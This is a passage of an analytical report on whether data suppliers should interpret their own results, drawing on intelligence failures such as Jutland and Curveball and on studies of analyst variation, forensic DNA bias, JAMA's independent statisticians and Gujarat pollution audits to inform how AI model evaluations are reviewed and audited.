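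The process worked badly in Vietnam. The agencies wanted a number they could all sign, so the military command could hold out for one it liked. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, accepted the compromise, although his own analysts had argued for a higher count and he could have published two totals, one with the militia and one without. Kent still ran the board, but his separation of analysts from policymakers offered little protection against a command that supplied the data, helped interpret them and was also fighting the war.

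Analysts with no budget at stake also made serious mistakes. In September 1962 Kent's office judged that the Soviets would probably not put offensive missiles in Cuba, and a month later a U-2 photographed them there. Brown blames Kent's separation, which in his view left the analysts unaware of how threatening the Soviets found the American missiles in Turkey. This is not very convincing, because those missiles were widely known. Kent thought that analysts and policymakers had been too close in their thinking. He explained in his lecture notes that if analysts call something probable and mean odds of three to one, they accept one chance in four of being wrong, but everyone gradually forgets that chance, especially when the policymakers already agree. The CIA's director, John McCone, suspected that missiles were coming, but he had only intuition to support his view and was away when the agencies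 approved the estimate.

Shared photographic interpretation dealt with a narrower problem: the Air Force, the Army and the CIA could each examine the same film and count a different number of missile sites, so that a debate about Soviet intentions became a debate about what the film showed. In January 1961 President Eisenhower approved a National Photographic Interpretation Center, which the CIA ran with staff from the military services. Its interpreters described what the photographs showed, and the agencies then debated what it meant for Soviet strength. The centre did not completely separate data from interpretation, since identifying a clearing in a forest as a launch site takes judgement, but no single service controlled that judgement any longer.

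The results for missiles were encouraging. The Air Force's dissenting figure in September 1961 was a quarter of what it had forecast a year earlier for about the same date, and the remaining disagreement was largely about sites that nobody had photographed clearly. It is hard to say how much the centre contributed, because the satellites arrived at almost the same time, and better pictures would have lowered the estimates whoever interpreted them. In Vietnam the centre could add little to estimates of the militia, because an aerial photograph can't show which villagers belong to it.

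## Intelligence history: collectors who were kept from interpreting

The armed services that misjudged Soviet bombers and Vietnamese militia had a large say in interpreting their own information. In other cases, collectors had too little say. Official inquiries and histories blame several well-known failures partly on the separation of the people who gathered information from those who judged it. The evidence for this explanation is much better for some failures than for others.

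### Room 40 at Jutland

In the First World War, the British Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, had a codebreaking section called Room 40. Its staff, many of them civilians, decrypted about 15,000 German messages. The Admiralty wanted naval specialists to judge what the messages meant, and it feared that the Germans would change their codes if they learned anyone was reading them. Almost everything that went from Room 40 to the fleet therefore needed the approval of Rear-Admiral Henry Oliver, the chief of the war staff.

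Room 40 did have one naval officer to interpret its messages, Commander Herbert Hope, who knew no German and nothing about codes. At first he sat in another part of the building and saw only a few selected messages, and his comments were of little use. After the head of the navy gave him access to everything in November 1914, he worked beside the codebreakers and improved both the translations and their interpretation. For a time he also corrected the Intelligence Division's reports on where German ships were, until the Admiralty stopped this to keep the codebreaking secret. One result, according to Naval Gazing's *Codebreaking and Jutland* (2022), a blogger's history, was that Admiral John Jellicoe, who commanded Britain's main fleet, believed in May 1916 that three powerful new ships had joined the German fleet. Room 40 knew they had not, but it was not allowed to check the reports he received.

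On 30 May Room 40 worked out that the German fleet was about to sail, and Jellicoe put to sea that evening. Around noon the next day Thomas Jackson, the Admiralty's director of operations, came to ask where the radio direction-finding stations placed DK, the call sign of the German commander, Admiral Reinhard Scheer. Room 40 correctly answered that DK was in Wilhelmshaven, the German base. But Scheer used DK only in harbour. When he sailed he took a different call sign and left DK to a station on shore, to mislead anyone listening. Room 40 knew this, but Jackson hadn't asked what the call sign meant.

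Oliver then told Jellicoe that the German flagship was still in port, so Jellicoe kept to an economical speed. About three hours later his scouting force met German battlecruisers at sea. The delay deprived the main fleet of valuable daylight, according to Naval Gazing, and both Jellicoe and Vice-Admiral David Beatty, who commanded the scouting force, lost confidence in what the Admiralty told them.

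Historians explain Room 40's silence in different ways. The Military Intelligence Museum's *1916* attributes it to nobody having told the codebreakers why Jackson wanted to know. Naval Gazing gives more weight to Jackson himself, who had visited only twice before, once to complain about the sharp edge of a box and once to say he was glad that a change of German keys had interrupted the supply of decrypts. The *Jutland Memoir*, a short note by the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, lists the call sign as faulty analysis without saying whose. A friendlier director might have got the full answer despite the division of labour, but it would not have depended on his friendliness if the organisation had expected its codebreakers to explain their data.

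That night Jellicoe was between Scheer and the German ports and had to guess which route Scheer would take home. Scheer headed for Horns Reef, off the Danish coast, and Room 40 decrypted a series of messages that pointed there. The table lists some of them, with times from *Decryption and Intelligence*, a reconstruction on a website about the battle.

| German message | Decrypted | What Jellicoe got |
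|---|---|---|
| Scheer asks for airships to scout Horns Reef early next day | 22:10 | Nothing |
| Main fleet's course, south-south-east | By 22:10 | Sent at 22:41; he saw it after midnight |
| Torpedo boats to join the main fleet, at Horns Reef, at 4 a.m. | 23:15 | Nothing |
| Main fleet's position and course at 11 p.m. | 23:50 | Nothing |
| Main fleet's position at 1 a.m. | 01:25 | Nothing |
| Main fleet's position and course at about 2:30 a.m. | 03:05 | Sent at 03:29 |

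Patrick Beesly, a historian of Room 40, counted sixteen useful decrypts that went to the operations staff during the night, of which the staff sent Jellicoe three. Jellicoe later wrote that if he had received everything, he would have had "little or no doubt" about Scheer's route. *The birth of Signals Intelligence*, by GCHQ, Room 40's modern British successor, suggests that Jutland might then have been a decisive victory.

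Most of this second loss came from secrecy and carelessness, and had little to do with who was allowed to interpret. Under a full bar on data suppliers interpreting their results, Jellicoe would have received all sixteen messages if the bar had worked as intended. Whoever copied out the order to the torpedo boats even left out its most important words, "with our main fleet".

One message did mislead Jellicoe because nobody explained it. A German light cruiser reported its fleet's position, but its navigator was wrong by about ten miles. The Admiralty passed the position on correctly, and Jellicoe saw that it was exactly where he was. A warning that ships in battle often misjudge their position might have kept him from dismissing the report. Without one, the report confirmed his low opinion of the Admiralty's information, and when the correct course arrived after midnight, he preferred his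 own instinct. The historian Jason Hines has argued against the usual story that Room 40 was brilliant and the Admiralty wasted its work. According to the one-line summary in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, Hines concludes that the system did work. He has a point, because anyone who plotted the correct course on a chart would have seen that it led to Horns Reef. The answer about DK did the most harm by making Jellicoe distrust accurate data that came later.

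### HMS Glorious

In June 1940 the codebreakers at Bletchley Park could not yet read the German navy's Enigma messages. Harry Hinsley, who was barely out of his teens, instead studied which stations transmitted, when and how much, a method called traffic analysis. On 8 June two German battlecruisers sank the aircraft carrier HMS Glorious and two destroyers off Norway, killing more than 1,500 men.

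Hinsley later wrote the official history of British wartime intelligence, which MPs quoted in a Commons debate about the sinking, recorded in Hansard (1999). According to the history, about a fortnight before the German ships sailed, Bletchley began to report that major warships were preparing to leave the Baltic and move up the Norwegian coast. Hinsley thought the Admiralty's scepticism understandable, because traffic analysis was untested and gave only broad clues. But he could find no good reason why the Admiralty refused to send the fleet even a "qualified warning".

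On this account, Bletchley was free to interpret its data and did so. The Admiralty received the interpretation, but its officers did not understand the method well enough to judge how much the interpretation was worth. The Admiralty seems to have noticed this itself. Spartacus Educational's *Francis Harry Hinsley* recounts that shortly after the sinking, the Admiralty's Operational Intelligence Centre invited Hinsley to London to explain how traffic analysis worked, so that its staff could react quickly the next time he rang.

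The Ministry of Defence disputes the story. In a written answer in Hansard (2000), a minister said that the ministry's historians had found the daily intelligence summaries from 1940, signed off by Hinsley himself. They reported more radio traffic in the western Baltic and the Kattegat, the strait between Denmark and Sweden, but experts at the time had attributed it to U-boats. If the summaries are complete, the Admiralty received data that could have indicated battlecruisers, but with an interpretation that attributed it to U-boats. However, the minister was replying to Hinsley's remarks on television and did not discuss the passage in Hinsley's official history. The written summaries also might not include what Hinsley said on the telephone.

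Hinsley was judging how his own warnings were received, and the ministry was defending its predecessor, so both had a stake in the dispute. Tam Dalyell, an MP who had been Hinsley's student, told the Commons that Hinsley was sometimes given to exaggeration. It is also uncertain how much a warning would have helped Glorious, which had no aircraft in the air, no proper lookouts and a crew at a low level of readiness, though a warning might have changed those things. In a lecture, Hinsley (1992) said that British forces couldn't use even the Enigma messages that Bletchley did read during the Norwegian campaign, because they lacked secure procedures and expertise. The loss of Glorious is therefore poor evidence against role separation. At most, it shows that permission to interpret achieves little if the recipient can't tell a good interpretation from a guess.

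### An agency that waited to be asked

The United States wrote a similar division into the rules of its signals intelligence agency. President Truman's memorandum of October 1952, which led to the creation of the National Security Agency (NSA), defined communications intelligence to exclude "the production and dissemination of finished intelligence". Finished intelligence is an interpretation of the combined evidence from all sources. Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, likewise directed the agency to collect, process and pass on signals intelligence, while analysts at the CIA and elsewhere produced the finished intelligence.

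This rule was much looser than a full ban on interpretation. NSA staff translated messages, worked out who was speaking and added comments, because they could not have produced anything readable otherwise. But the rule made other agencies the NSA's customers, and the NSA got used to answering their requests.

The national commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which reported in 2004, described a case that showed the harm this habit could do. Around the end of 1999 the NSA intercepted communications suggesting that men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem would travel to Malaysia, and passed this on. The CIA identified Khalid as Khalid al-Mihdhar and discovered that he had a visa for the United States, but it did not know who Nawaf was. The NSA's own database held earlier material from the same sources, some of which it had never reported, and a search would quickly have suggested the name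 Nawaf al-Hazmi. The State Department could then have found that he had a visa too, issued in the same city at almost the same time. Both men helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

The commission explained that the NSA did not consider researching the names its job. It would have responded energetically to a request, but nobody made one. No directive stopped it from searching its own database, since matching a surname to a first name is not finished intelligence. Habits are harder to change than rules, and the rule about who writes the final assessment had probably helped to create a habit of not being curious.

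In January 2000 the CIA already knew enough about al-Mihdhar to put him on a watchlist, and in March it learned that al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but it put neither man on the list until August 2001. The CIA had no rule against interpretation. Much of the blame belongs to its failure to tell other agencies what it knew, so the missing surname alone doesn't explain the attack.

### Curveball

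The best-documented case is an Iraqi chemical engineer, codenamed Curveball, who sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He said he had helped build mobile laboratories in which Iraq made biological weapons, and had seen an accident at one of them in 1998 that killed twelve people. None of it was true. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies nevertheless told the government with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and they relied almost entirely on him for their claims about the mobile laboratories. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated Curveball's story to the UN Security Council as an eyewitness account.

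A presidential commission under Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reconstructed the affair in 2005. The man's information had passed through several organisations, and each knew something different about him.

| Body | Its part | What it knew about the source |
|---|---|---|
| Germany's foreign intelligence service | Questioned him until September 2001 | His behaviour, and growing reasons to doubt him |
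| Defense HUMINT Service, the Pentagon's service for human sources | Sent almost 100 reports on to American agencies | What the Germans passed on; it did not check him |
| The CIA's European operations staff | Dealt with the German service | From autumn 2002, that a German official suspected he was inventing things |
| The CIA's weapons analysts | Judged what the reports meant | Mainly the reports themselves |

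The Germans would not let the Americans interview Curveball. Only one American official met him before the war, at a medical test in May 2000 for signs of exposure to a biological agent. The official noticed that Curveball seemed to have a hangover and spoke good English, although the Germans had said he spoke none. Such impressions don't fit easily into a report about fermenters and trailers. The analysts received pages of technical detail, which made Curveball seem more credible than he did in person.

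The Defense HUMINT Service saw its role as passing on reports and thought that judging Curveball's truthfulness was someone else's job. The analysts, meanwhile, could reasonably suppose that a service which had circulated almost 100 of his reports had some confidence in him. This division of labour left the judgement of his truthfulness undone. A rule that a data supplier must not interpret does not settle who checks whether the data are real, and the supplier can easily come to think that checking is interpretation too.

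The analysts also made mistakes that had nothing to do with the boundary. Satellite pictures showed a wall where Curveball said the mobile units drove in and out, and analysts explained it as Iraqi deception. In late 2002, after a German official had warned the head of the CIA's European division that Curveball might be a fabricator, the division's staff argued about him with the weapons analysts, who defended him. By then the analysts had spent two years building an assessment on his reports. Learning more about the source would have helped them most before they had a position to protect.

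The same doubts also came too late to change Powell's speech. The official who had met Curveball saw a draft in February 2003 and wrote to a colleague about his concerns. The colleague replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said. Senior CIA officials later denied that anyone had told them how serious the doubts were. The CIA first interviewed Curveball in March 2004 and withdrew his reports soon afterwards. Travel records showed he had not been in Iraq at the time of the accident he described.

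The October 2002 estimate also cited other sources for the laboratories. One was a defector whom the Defense Intelligence Agency had judged a fabricator in May 2002. The agency had circulated a warning but had not withdrawn his original report, so analysts kept using it. In *A Holistic Vision for the Analytic Unit*, Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues (2006) describe a related problem from their reviews of the intelligence on Iraq. To protect a source, American collectors often described him differently in different reports, so analysts thought several people were confirming each other.

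The effect on an estimate can be large. Suppose each independent source multiplies the odds that a claim is true by three, so three sources multiply them by 27. If all three are actually the same man, the correct factor is three, and the analyst's odds are nine times too high. No analyst can correct this by reading the reports more carefully, because the collector has removed the information that would show the sources are the same.

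### The Butler Review

Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, led Britain's own inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq. The inquiry's July 2004 report supports two conclusions that seem to conflict.

The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), also called MI6, recruits and runs agents abroad. The officer who ran an agent produced the reports, and a Requirements officer checked whether they were good enough to send to the rest of the government. This internal check used to be strong, but after staff cuts in the 1990s SIS brought the two functions closer together, and Requirements officers became less independent of the teams that needed the agents to look productive. When SIS reviewed its Iraqi sources after the war, it found that several of the main ones were unreliable or doubtful. Butler thought the weakened checks were one reason, along with long chains of sub-sources and heavy demand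 for information from a country where SIS had few agents.

This is evidence for some role separation. A case officer who has spent a year recruiting an agent is in a similar position to an evaluator who has spent a year building a test. But the Requirements officers worked inside the service and could learn who an agent was and how he knew what he claimed to know. They had access to the same facts as the case officers, but less reason to want the agent to be right.

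Butler also criticised SIS for withholding a report that outside experts should have seen. In September 2002 SIS received the report, from a new source still on trial, about Iraqi production of chemical and biological weapons. It showed the report to the prime minister, but not to the specialists on those weapons in the Defence Intelligence Staff. Those specialists thought that the government's forthcoming public dossier was too certain about chemical weapons. Their superiors assured them that other intelligence they could not see settled the matter. SIS withdrew the report in July 2003 because it no longer believed the source.

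The specialists best able to judge this report's content never saw it. SIS knew how new the source was, but it lacked the knowledge of weapons production needed to assess what the report said. If the specialists had seen it, they would at least have had a chance to object before the dossier came out, though no one can say whether they would have spotted the problem from one report.

### What the reformers changed

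After the war, the agencies mostly tried to tell analysts more about sources while keeping collection and analysis separate. In February 2004 Jami Miscik, who ran the CIA's analysis, said that analysts had sometimes mistaken one source for several and that they would now learn more about where reports came from. By 2007 the heads of the main American collecting agencies had to formally assess the strengths, weaknesses and credibility of the sources behind the key judgements in each national estimate. A directive that year required analysts to describe their sources to readers. In Britain, SIS strengthened its Requirements side again.

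Kerr and colleagues wanted to go further and create permanent positions in the most important analytic units for experts from the NSA and other collecting agencies, with individuals rotating through them. Less urgent subjects would get one generalist who understood all the collection systems. They blamed the separation of collectors from analysts for poor collection as well as poor analysis, because collectors who don't know what analysts are trying to find out tend to gather whatever is easiest. The agencies had placed collectors with analysts before, but only one or two, for short periods. Some collectors objected that they did better work among colleagues with the same specialism. Kerr and colleagues conceded that this might be partly true but thought it a poor excuse for what had happened before the Iraq war.

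Their paper is somewhat biased. The group's members were former managers of analysis, and they proposed that the analytic unit set collection priorities and control spending on its target. They also found that divisions between analysts had done harm. Weapons specialists and experts on Iraqi politics had written largely separate assessments, and the weapons specialists had come to dominate. Seating a collector beside the weapons analysts would not have given them the political experts' knowledge.

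It is hard to tell whether the reforms worked. Estimates now include better explanations of their sources, but much of the evidence that would show whether the estimates are also more accurate remains classified. Requiring collectors to vouch for their own sources also has a weakness, because they have an interest in the answer. The Requirements officers were meant to deal with that conflict of interest.

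### What carries over to AI testing

All these cases come from inquiries into disasters. Inquiries aren't held when a rule keeps a collector's bad opinion out of an estimate, so the historical record gives little evidence of how often separation helps. The failures do show ways that knowledge gets lost, some of which apply to AI testing.

AI evaluators could face a question much like Jackson's about DK. A regulator might ask for a model's success rate at a fixed budget, and the evaluator might know that the rate was still climbing when the budget ran out. If the evaluator answers only the question, its answer will be accurate but unhelpful, as Room 40's was. Any rule that restricts interpretation should therefore let the data supplier say that a question is the wrong one, or that a true answer is likely to mislead.

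AI test results can mislead readers in the same way as Curveball's reports. A result may pass from an evaluator to a developer's system card, then to a government summary and a newspaper, and someone who reads all four may think that several bodies have confirmed it. Different tests can also share a flaw without anyone noticing, for example if two evaluators use the same faulty harness. Each body that passes on a result should say where the result came from and whether it checked anything.

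The Requirements officers may be the most useful model. Before publication, an evaluator could have the transcripts and scoring examined by someone outside the testing team who has full access and no stake in the test's success. This reviewer could still draw on the testers' knowledge. However, the review would not add any independence from the developer if the reviewer and the testers shared an employer that the developer paid.

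The comparison fails in an important respect because a spy agency finds its data, whereas an AI evaluator creates them. Room 40 had no influence over what Scheer transmitted, but an evaluator designs the test, and a different design would have produced different data from the same model. Evaluators therefore know more about the origin of their data than Room 40 could know about Scheer's, so more information would be lost if they stayed silent. They also have far more opportunity to influence a result before there are any data to interpret. The intelligence cases can't show what to do about that influence, because a collector who invented intercepts would be committing fraud.

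Creating data has the compensating advantage that someone else can create them again. Nobody could rerun the German fleet's voyage with the correct call sign, but a second team can rerun an intrusion test if it has the model, the harness and the budget. It can then recover knowledge that the first team failed to pass on. In practice, the developer decides whether the second team gets the model. Among the intelligence cases, only the German refusal to let Americans meet Curveball is much like this, though there a friendly service controlled access, whereas in AI testing the company whose product is being examined controls it.

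AI evaluators also have less need for secrecy than intelligence services, which hide how they obtained a report because exposure can end their access or get an agent killed. An evaluator can publish most of its methods and still be able to test, except for hazardous material and questions that future models might train on. Evaluators could therefore include with their results many of the kinds of details that were missing in the intelligence cases, unless a developer's confidentiality terms prevent it.

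Finally, events often show whether a military intelligence judgement was right. Jellicoe learned within hours that the German fleet was not in port, and inspectors searched Iraq for the laboratories after the invasion. If an evaluator concludes that an AI model is unlikely to help someone cause a catastrophe, years without one may not show whether the judgement was right or the world was lucky.

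## Controlled studies of who interprets the data

Studies with a comparison group also include cases in which nothing went wrong, unlike the inquiries behind the intelligence cases. None of the studies below tests a rule that stops AI evaluators from interpreting their results. They come from social science, forensic science, medicine and pollution control, and each varies the analyst's choices, what the analyst knows about the case, who employs the analyst, or who hires and pays the people who supply the data.

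### One football data set, 29 teams

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Their data covered 2,053 players in the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain, and the 3,147 referees those players had met during their careers. Two people who did not know the research question rated the players' skin tone from photographs. Then 29 teams, of 61 analysts in total, each decided how to answer the question from the same data.

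The teams reported their results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means players with the darskest and lightest skin have the same odds of a red card, and a ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high for players with the darkest skin. The estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams (69%) found a statistically significant effect, one that chance alone would rarely produce, and nine did not. No team found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

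The full range of estimates exaggerates how much the teams disagreed. The highest estimate, 2.93, had a margin of error running from 0.11 to almost 79, and the next highest, 2.88, was also very uncertain. Apart from those two and one estimate of 1.71, every estimate fell between 0.89 and 1.48. Even that narrower range runs from no sign of bias to odds nearly 50% higher.

Much of the variation came from decisions about what to adjust for. A defender may get more red cards than a striker whatever his skin tone, so most teams adjusted for a player's position. Some also adjusted for height, weight, age or goals scored, and the 29 teams used 21 different combinations. One team leader noticed that adjusting for a player's league and club might explain why some teams had found no effect. The records gave only the club a player belonged to when the data were collected, but he might have received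 his red cards at other clubs. The organisers asked the ten teams that had made these adjustments to rerun their analyses without them, and let each team choose which version to keep.

The teams had also reviewed one another's methods before their final analyses, which should have made those analyses more similar. Neither the analysts' expertise, their earlier beliefs about referees, nor other teams' ratings of their methods readily explained the differences.

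*One data set, many analysts* argues that the question was vague because it did not specify which players were of interest, or whether to adjust for league, position or the referee's experience. Teams may therefore have disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. The objection is fair, but it doesn't help AI evaluators much, because "Could this model break into a company's network?" is at least as vague. It leaves open which company, how much money the attacker has and how many attempts count.

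None of the analysts in the football study had collected the data or had an obvious stake in the answer. The study therefore isolates the analysts' choices and cannot show whether suppliers interpret data better or worse than outsiders. It does give less reason to expect a neutral answer from an outsider, because moving interpretation away from the supplier may only replace one defensible set of choices with another.

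A study of a single question might happen to use one that is unusually open to interpretation. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026) describes a much broader test. A large group of researchers sampled 100 published studies, took one claim from each, and gave the original data to at least five analysts per claim. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% supported the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Every analyst supported the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half did for 80.

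If every reanalysis had the same 74% chance of agreeing with the original, all five would agree only about 22% of the time (0.74⁵). The actual figure was 34%, which suggests that the disagreement was concentrated in certain claims. Some conclusions depend much more on the analyst than others, and a few extra analyses can help to identify them. Nearly half of the conclusions from experiments held up in every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies.

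One result is close to a comparison between a study's own authors and outsiders. The average effect was 0.73 standard deviations in the original papers but 0.49 in the reanalyses, although the medians, 0.43 and 0.35, were closer. Aczel and colleagues say that the original authors may have leaned towards large effects, the reanalysts towards small ones, or both. The way the project selected claims could also explain the gap. It took claims that rested on a statistically significant published result, and a paper is more likely to have one if its authors happened to choose an analysis that made the effect look big. New analysts would then tend to find smaller effects even if nobody was biased.

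The reanalysts could read the original paper, which may have made them more likely to use its method, though scientists also gain from finding something new. The project left out papers whose data it could not get or whose results it had tried and failed to reproduce, so the published literature as a whole may be less robust than the reanalysed papers.

### DNA evidence without the story

An analyst's choices can also depend on what the analyst has heard about the case. This can easily happen with a DNA mixture, which contains genetic material from several people. The laboratory produces a chart of peaks, and the analyst has to decide which peaks are real, which are by-products of the process, and whether a suspect's profile could be part of the mixture.

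For *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation* (2011), Dror and Hampikian used a DNA mixture from a gang rape in Georgia. One attacker had agreed to testify against the other suspects in return for a lighter sentence, and the original analysis was done with background information about the case, according to Forensic Resources' *DNA mixture analysis*. The original finding was that a suspect called Robinson could not be excluded. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data to 17 other DNA examiners without the background information. Only one agreed with the original finding. Four called the evidence inconclusive and 12 excluded Robinson, according to Your Expert Witness' *Fallible DNA evidence can mean prison or freedom*.

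The comparison is weak evidence that context biases experts, though people often cite it as proof. Only two analysts knew the context, as BlueSci (2012) explains, and they had worked on the same case, so it is safer to treat their conclusion as one judgement. That makes 18 judgements, of which two were "cannot be excluded". If context made no difference, there would still be a one in nine chance that the original judgement was one of those two. Assignment to the two groups was also not random, so the groups may have differed in training or laboratory rules.

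The evidence for disagreement among the 17 is stronger. They had the same data and the same lack of background, yet they gave three different answers to a question that could help send a man to prison. This disagreement over the same data resembles the result of the football study.

Forensic scientists have proposed a remedy called sequential unmasking, in which the examiner records a judgement before seeing information that might influence it. Krane, a biologist at Wright State University who helped to propose it in 2008, gives the central rule in his lecture slides: examiners should write down their conclusions about a crime-scene sample before they look at any suspect's reference profile. Otherwise an ambiguous peak may start to look real because the suspect has one in the same place. *DNA and the law in Italy*, an article on a murder case in Perugia, also says that examiners must separate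 real peaks from by-products without consulting the suspect's profile.

In sequential unmasking, the same examiner does all the interpretation, and only the order of the information changes. The written record lets a court see whether the examiner changed a judgement after learning who the suspect was. Cybergenetics (2016) objects that bias can still enter when people choose the data, analyse them and make the comparison. The objection is reasonable, though the company has an interest in it because it promotes computer interpretation as the alternative. Dror and Hampikian's study doesn't settle the objection, because nobody in the study used sequential unmasking.

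An AI evaluator could use the same idea with little extra work. In the intrusion test, a reviewer could record which runs counted as break-ins without knowing which company's model produced them or what the team expected. The reviewer would then learn this information, and any changes to the initial judgments would be recorded. The reviewer would still need some background at the start, since someone who doesn't know that a server crashed will misread two of the failures. The evaluator would have to separate facts about how the data were produced, which the reviewer needs, from facts about what other people hope to find, which can wait. The reviewer may also be able to tell which company made a model from its style.

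### *JAMA*'s second statistician

In July 2005 *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, began requiring an independent statistical analysis of any company-sponsored trial that only the company's own statisticians had analysed. It introduced the rule after several prominent trials turned out to have unreliable data, poor statistics or incomplete reports.

In *Publication of Clinical Trials in JAMA*, a January 2008 editorial, Fontanarosa and DeAngelis wrote that the independent statistician had to work at an academic institution, such as a medical school or a government research institute. The statistician would receive the study protocol and all the raw data, decide whether the planned analysis was appropriate, and carry out a separate one. The company could still design the trial and supply the data, but the published paper had to report the independent results.

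In *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies after Introducing a Requirement*, Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues (2010) counted the randomised trials published in *JAMA*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet* in the three years before and the three years after *JAMA* introduced its rule. The other two journals had no such rule. "Industry trials" here include those that a company only partly funded or only supplied with materials.

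| Journal | All trials, before | All trials, after | Industry trials, before | Industry trials, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* | 178 | 133 | 107 | 63 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 258 | 276 | 155 | 196 |
| *The Lancet* | 199 | 210 | 106 | 129 |

*JAMA* published 44 fewer industry trials but only one fewer trial of any other kind, while its two rivals published more industry trials than before. Companies seem to have taken their trials elsewhere, and there were rumours of a boycott when the rule came in.

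The breakdown by type of funding fits that explanation less well. Trials that companies had paid for entirely fell by about a fifth, from 49 to 39. Jointly funded trials fell from 23 to 5, and trials for which a company had only provided materials fell from 35 to 19. Academics usually analyse trials of these last two kinds, so the rule should hardly have affected them. This surprised Wager and colleagues, who could not rule out that something else had changed.

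It is also unclear whether companies sent *JAMA* fewer trials or its editors accepted fewer. Fontanarosa and DeAngelis wrote that the number of randomised trials submitted had risen every year since the rule began. Submissions of all kinds fell from 5,744 in 2005 to 5,354 in 2006, then partly recovered. When Wager and colleagues asked for acceptance rates by source of funding, the journal said these were not available.

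In June 2013 *JAMA* dropped its requirement for independent statistical analysis of industry-funded trials. No other major journal had copied it, according to American Medical News' *JAMA changes editorial policy on trial-data analysis* (2013), and some people in universities and industry saw it as a barrier to publication. Howard Bauchner, who had become editor two years earlier, also thought that the reporting of trials had improved. Policy & Medicine's *JAMA drops requirement for independent statistical analysis for industry funded trials* (2013) quotes him as writing that the extra analyses "generally did not result in meaningful changes in the study results". The journal still asked for the protocol, the analysis plan and an explanation of any change to them, and kept the right to demand the whole data set.

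Bauchner's observation is weaker evidence against the rule than it sounds. A company that expects a stranger to redo its sums has a good reason to do them properly the first time, and a company with something to hide could submit to another journal. In either case the independent statistician would find little to correct. *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials*, a systematic review, cites the argument that independent analysis creates "a strong incentive for honest behaviour". Against that, Rothman and Evans (2006), in *More on JAMA's policy on industry sponsored studies*, pointed out that academic statisticians have biases of their own and don't usually face the scrutiny that drug regulators give to companies. (Rothman's employer, a nonprofit, did work for drug companies as well as for government agencies.)

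Although 29 teams disagreed about red cards, a second statistician seldom changed the result of a drug trial. The main reason is probably that a trial normally has a plan, written in advance, that states the outcome and how to analyse it. With most of the choices already made, it matters less who does the analysis. That would also fit the finding that experiments held up better under reanalysis than other studies. For AI tests, this suggests that a good plan fixed before testing might provide some of the benefit people expect from a separate interpreter. If the plan is poor, an independent statistician who only analyses the results can't change how the data were collected.

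Perhaps the clearest lesson from *JAMA* is that a rule only one body adopts may send work elsewhere. Wager and colleagues noted that if *JAMA*'s rule just moved industry trials to less demanding journals, it did almost nothing for medicine as a whole. An evaluator that required outside interpretation when its competitors did not could lose developers in the same way.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

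The studies so far assume that the data are honest, but pollution data from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat often weren't. Since 1996 a court order had required plants with a high potential for pollution to get a yearly audit. Certified auditors visited three times a year, measured the pollution, recommended improvements and reported to the state regulator. An auditor who cheated could lose the certificate, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, which for most plants was less than a proper audit cost, so auditors were presumably skipping some measurements and making up the numbers.

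Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that covered 473 plants. In each of two industrial regions, they randomly selected half the plants for a new system that required each plant to use an auditor the researchers had assigned at random. A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. A technical agency returned unannounced to recheck readings, each of which had a 20% chance of being selected. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

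Under the old system, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and suspiciously many readings were just below it. Auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass under the new system. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. The improvement remained when Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's work under the two systems, so it did not come only from bringing in more honest people. The same auditors were more honest about some plants than others, depending on who had hired them and whether anyone might check.

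The experiment can't show which part of the package had the largest effect, because every plant in the new system got all of it. Some non-randomized evidence suggests that paying for accuracy helped separately. The rechecks must have been hard to ignore, since if each reading had an independent one-in-five chance of a recheck, an auditor who invented ten readings would have had only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of none being rechecked.

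This is the strongest of the studies, but it tested auditors' independence from the plant and has almost nothing to do with role separation. In both groups, auditors took the measurements and wrote the report, and the regulator decided how to respond. Barring auditors from all interpretation would have done little good in Gujarat, because the numbers they reported were false. It would also have meant losing their advice on controlling pollution, which counts as interpretation.

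In Gujarat, a legal duty to have an audit didn't produce honest audits either. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large AI developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. If developers may choose and pay their auditors, the arrangement will closely resemble Gujarat's old one, which is an argument for a pooled fund like the one Kalkar and colleagues propose. But Gujarat's auditors competed on price in a market where the plants, the auditors and the regulator all expected unreliable figures, and nobody has shown anything comparable among AI evaluators. Repeating an AI test is also harder than measuring a chimney's emissions a second time, because the second team needs the developer's model.

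### What an experiment on AI evaluators could look like

Researchers could not repeat the Gujarat experiment with AI developers, because there are too few large ones to assign at random. They could more easily randomise the people who interpret test results. They could give three groups the complete records of a finished test and ask each to predict how the same model would perform on tasks the researchers had held back, or after another team had spent longer on elicitation. The groups would be the people who ran the test, outsiders with only the data and a description of the method, and outsiders who could also question the testers.

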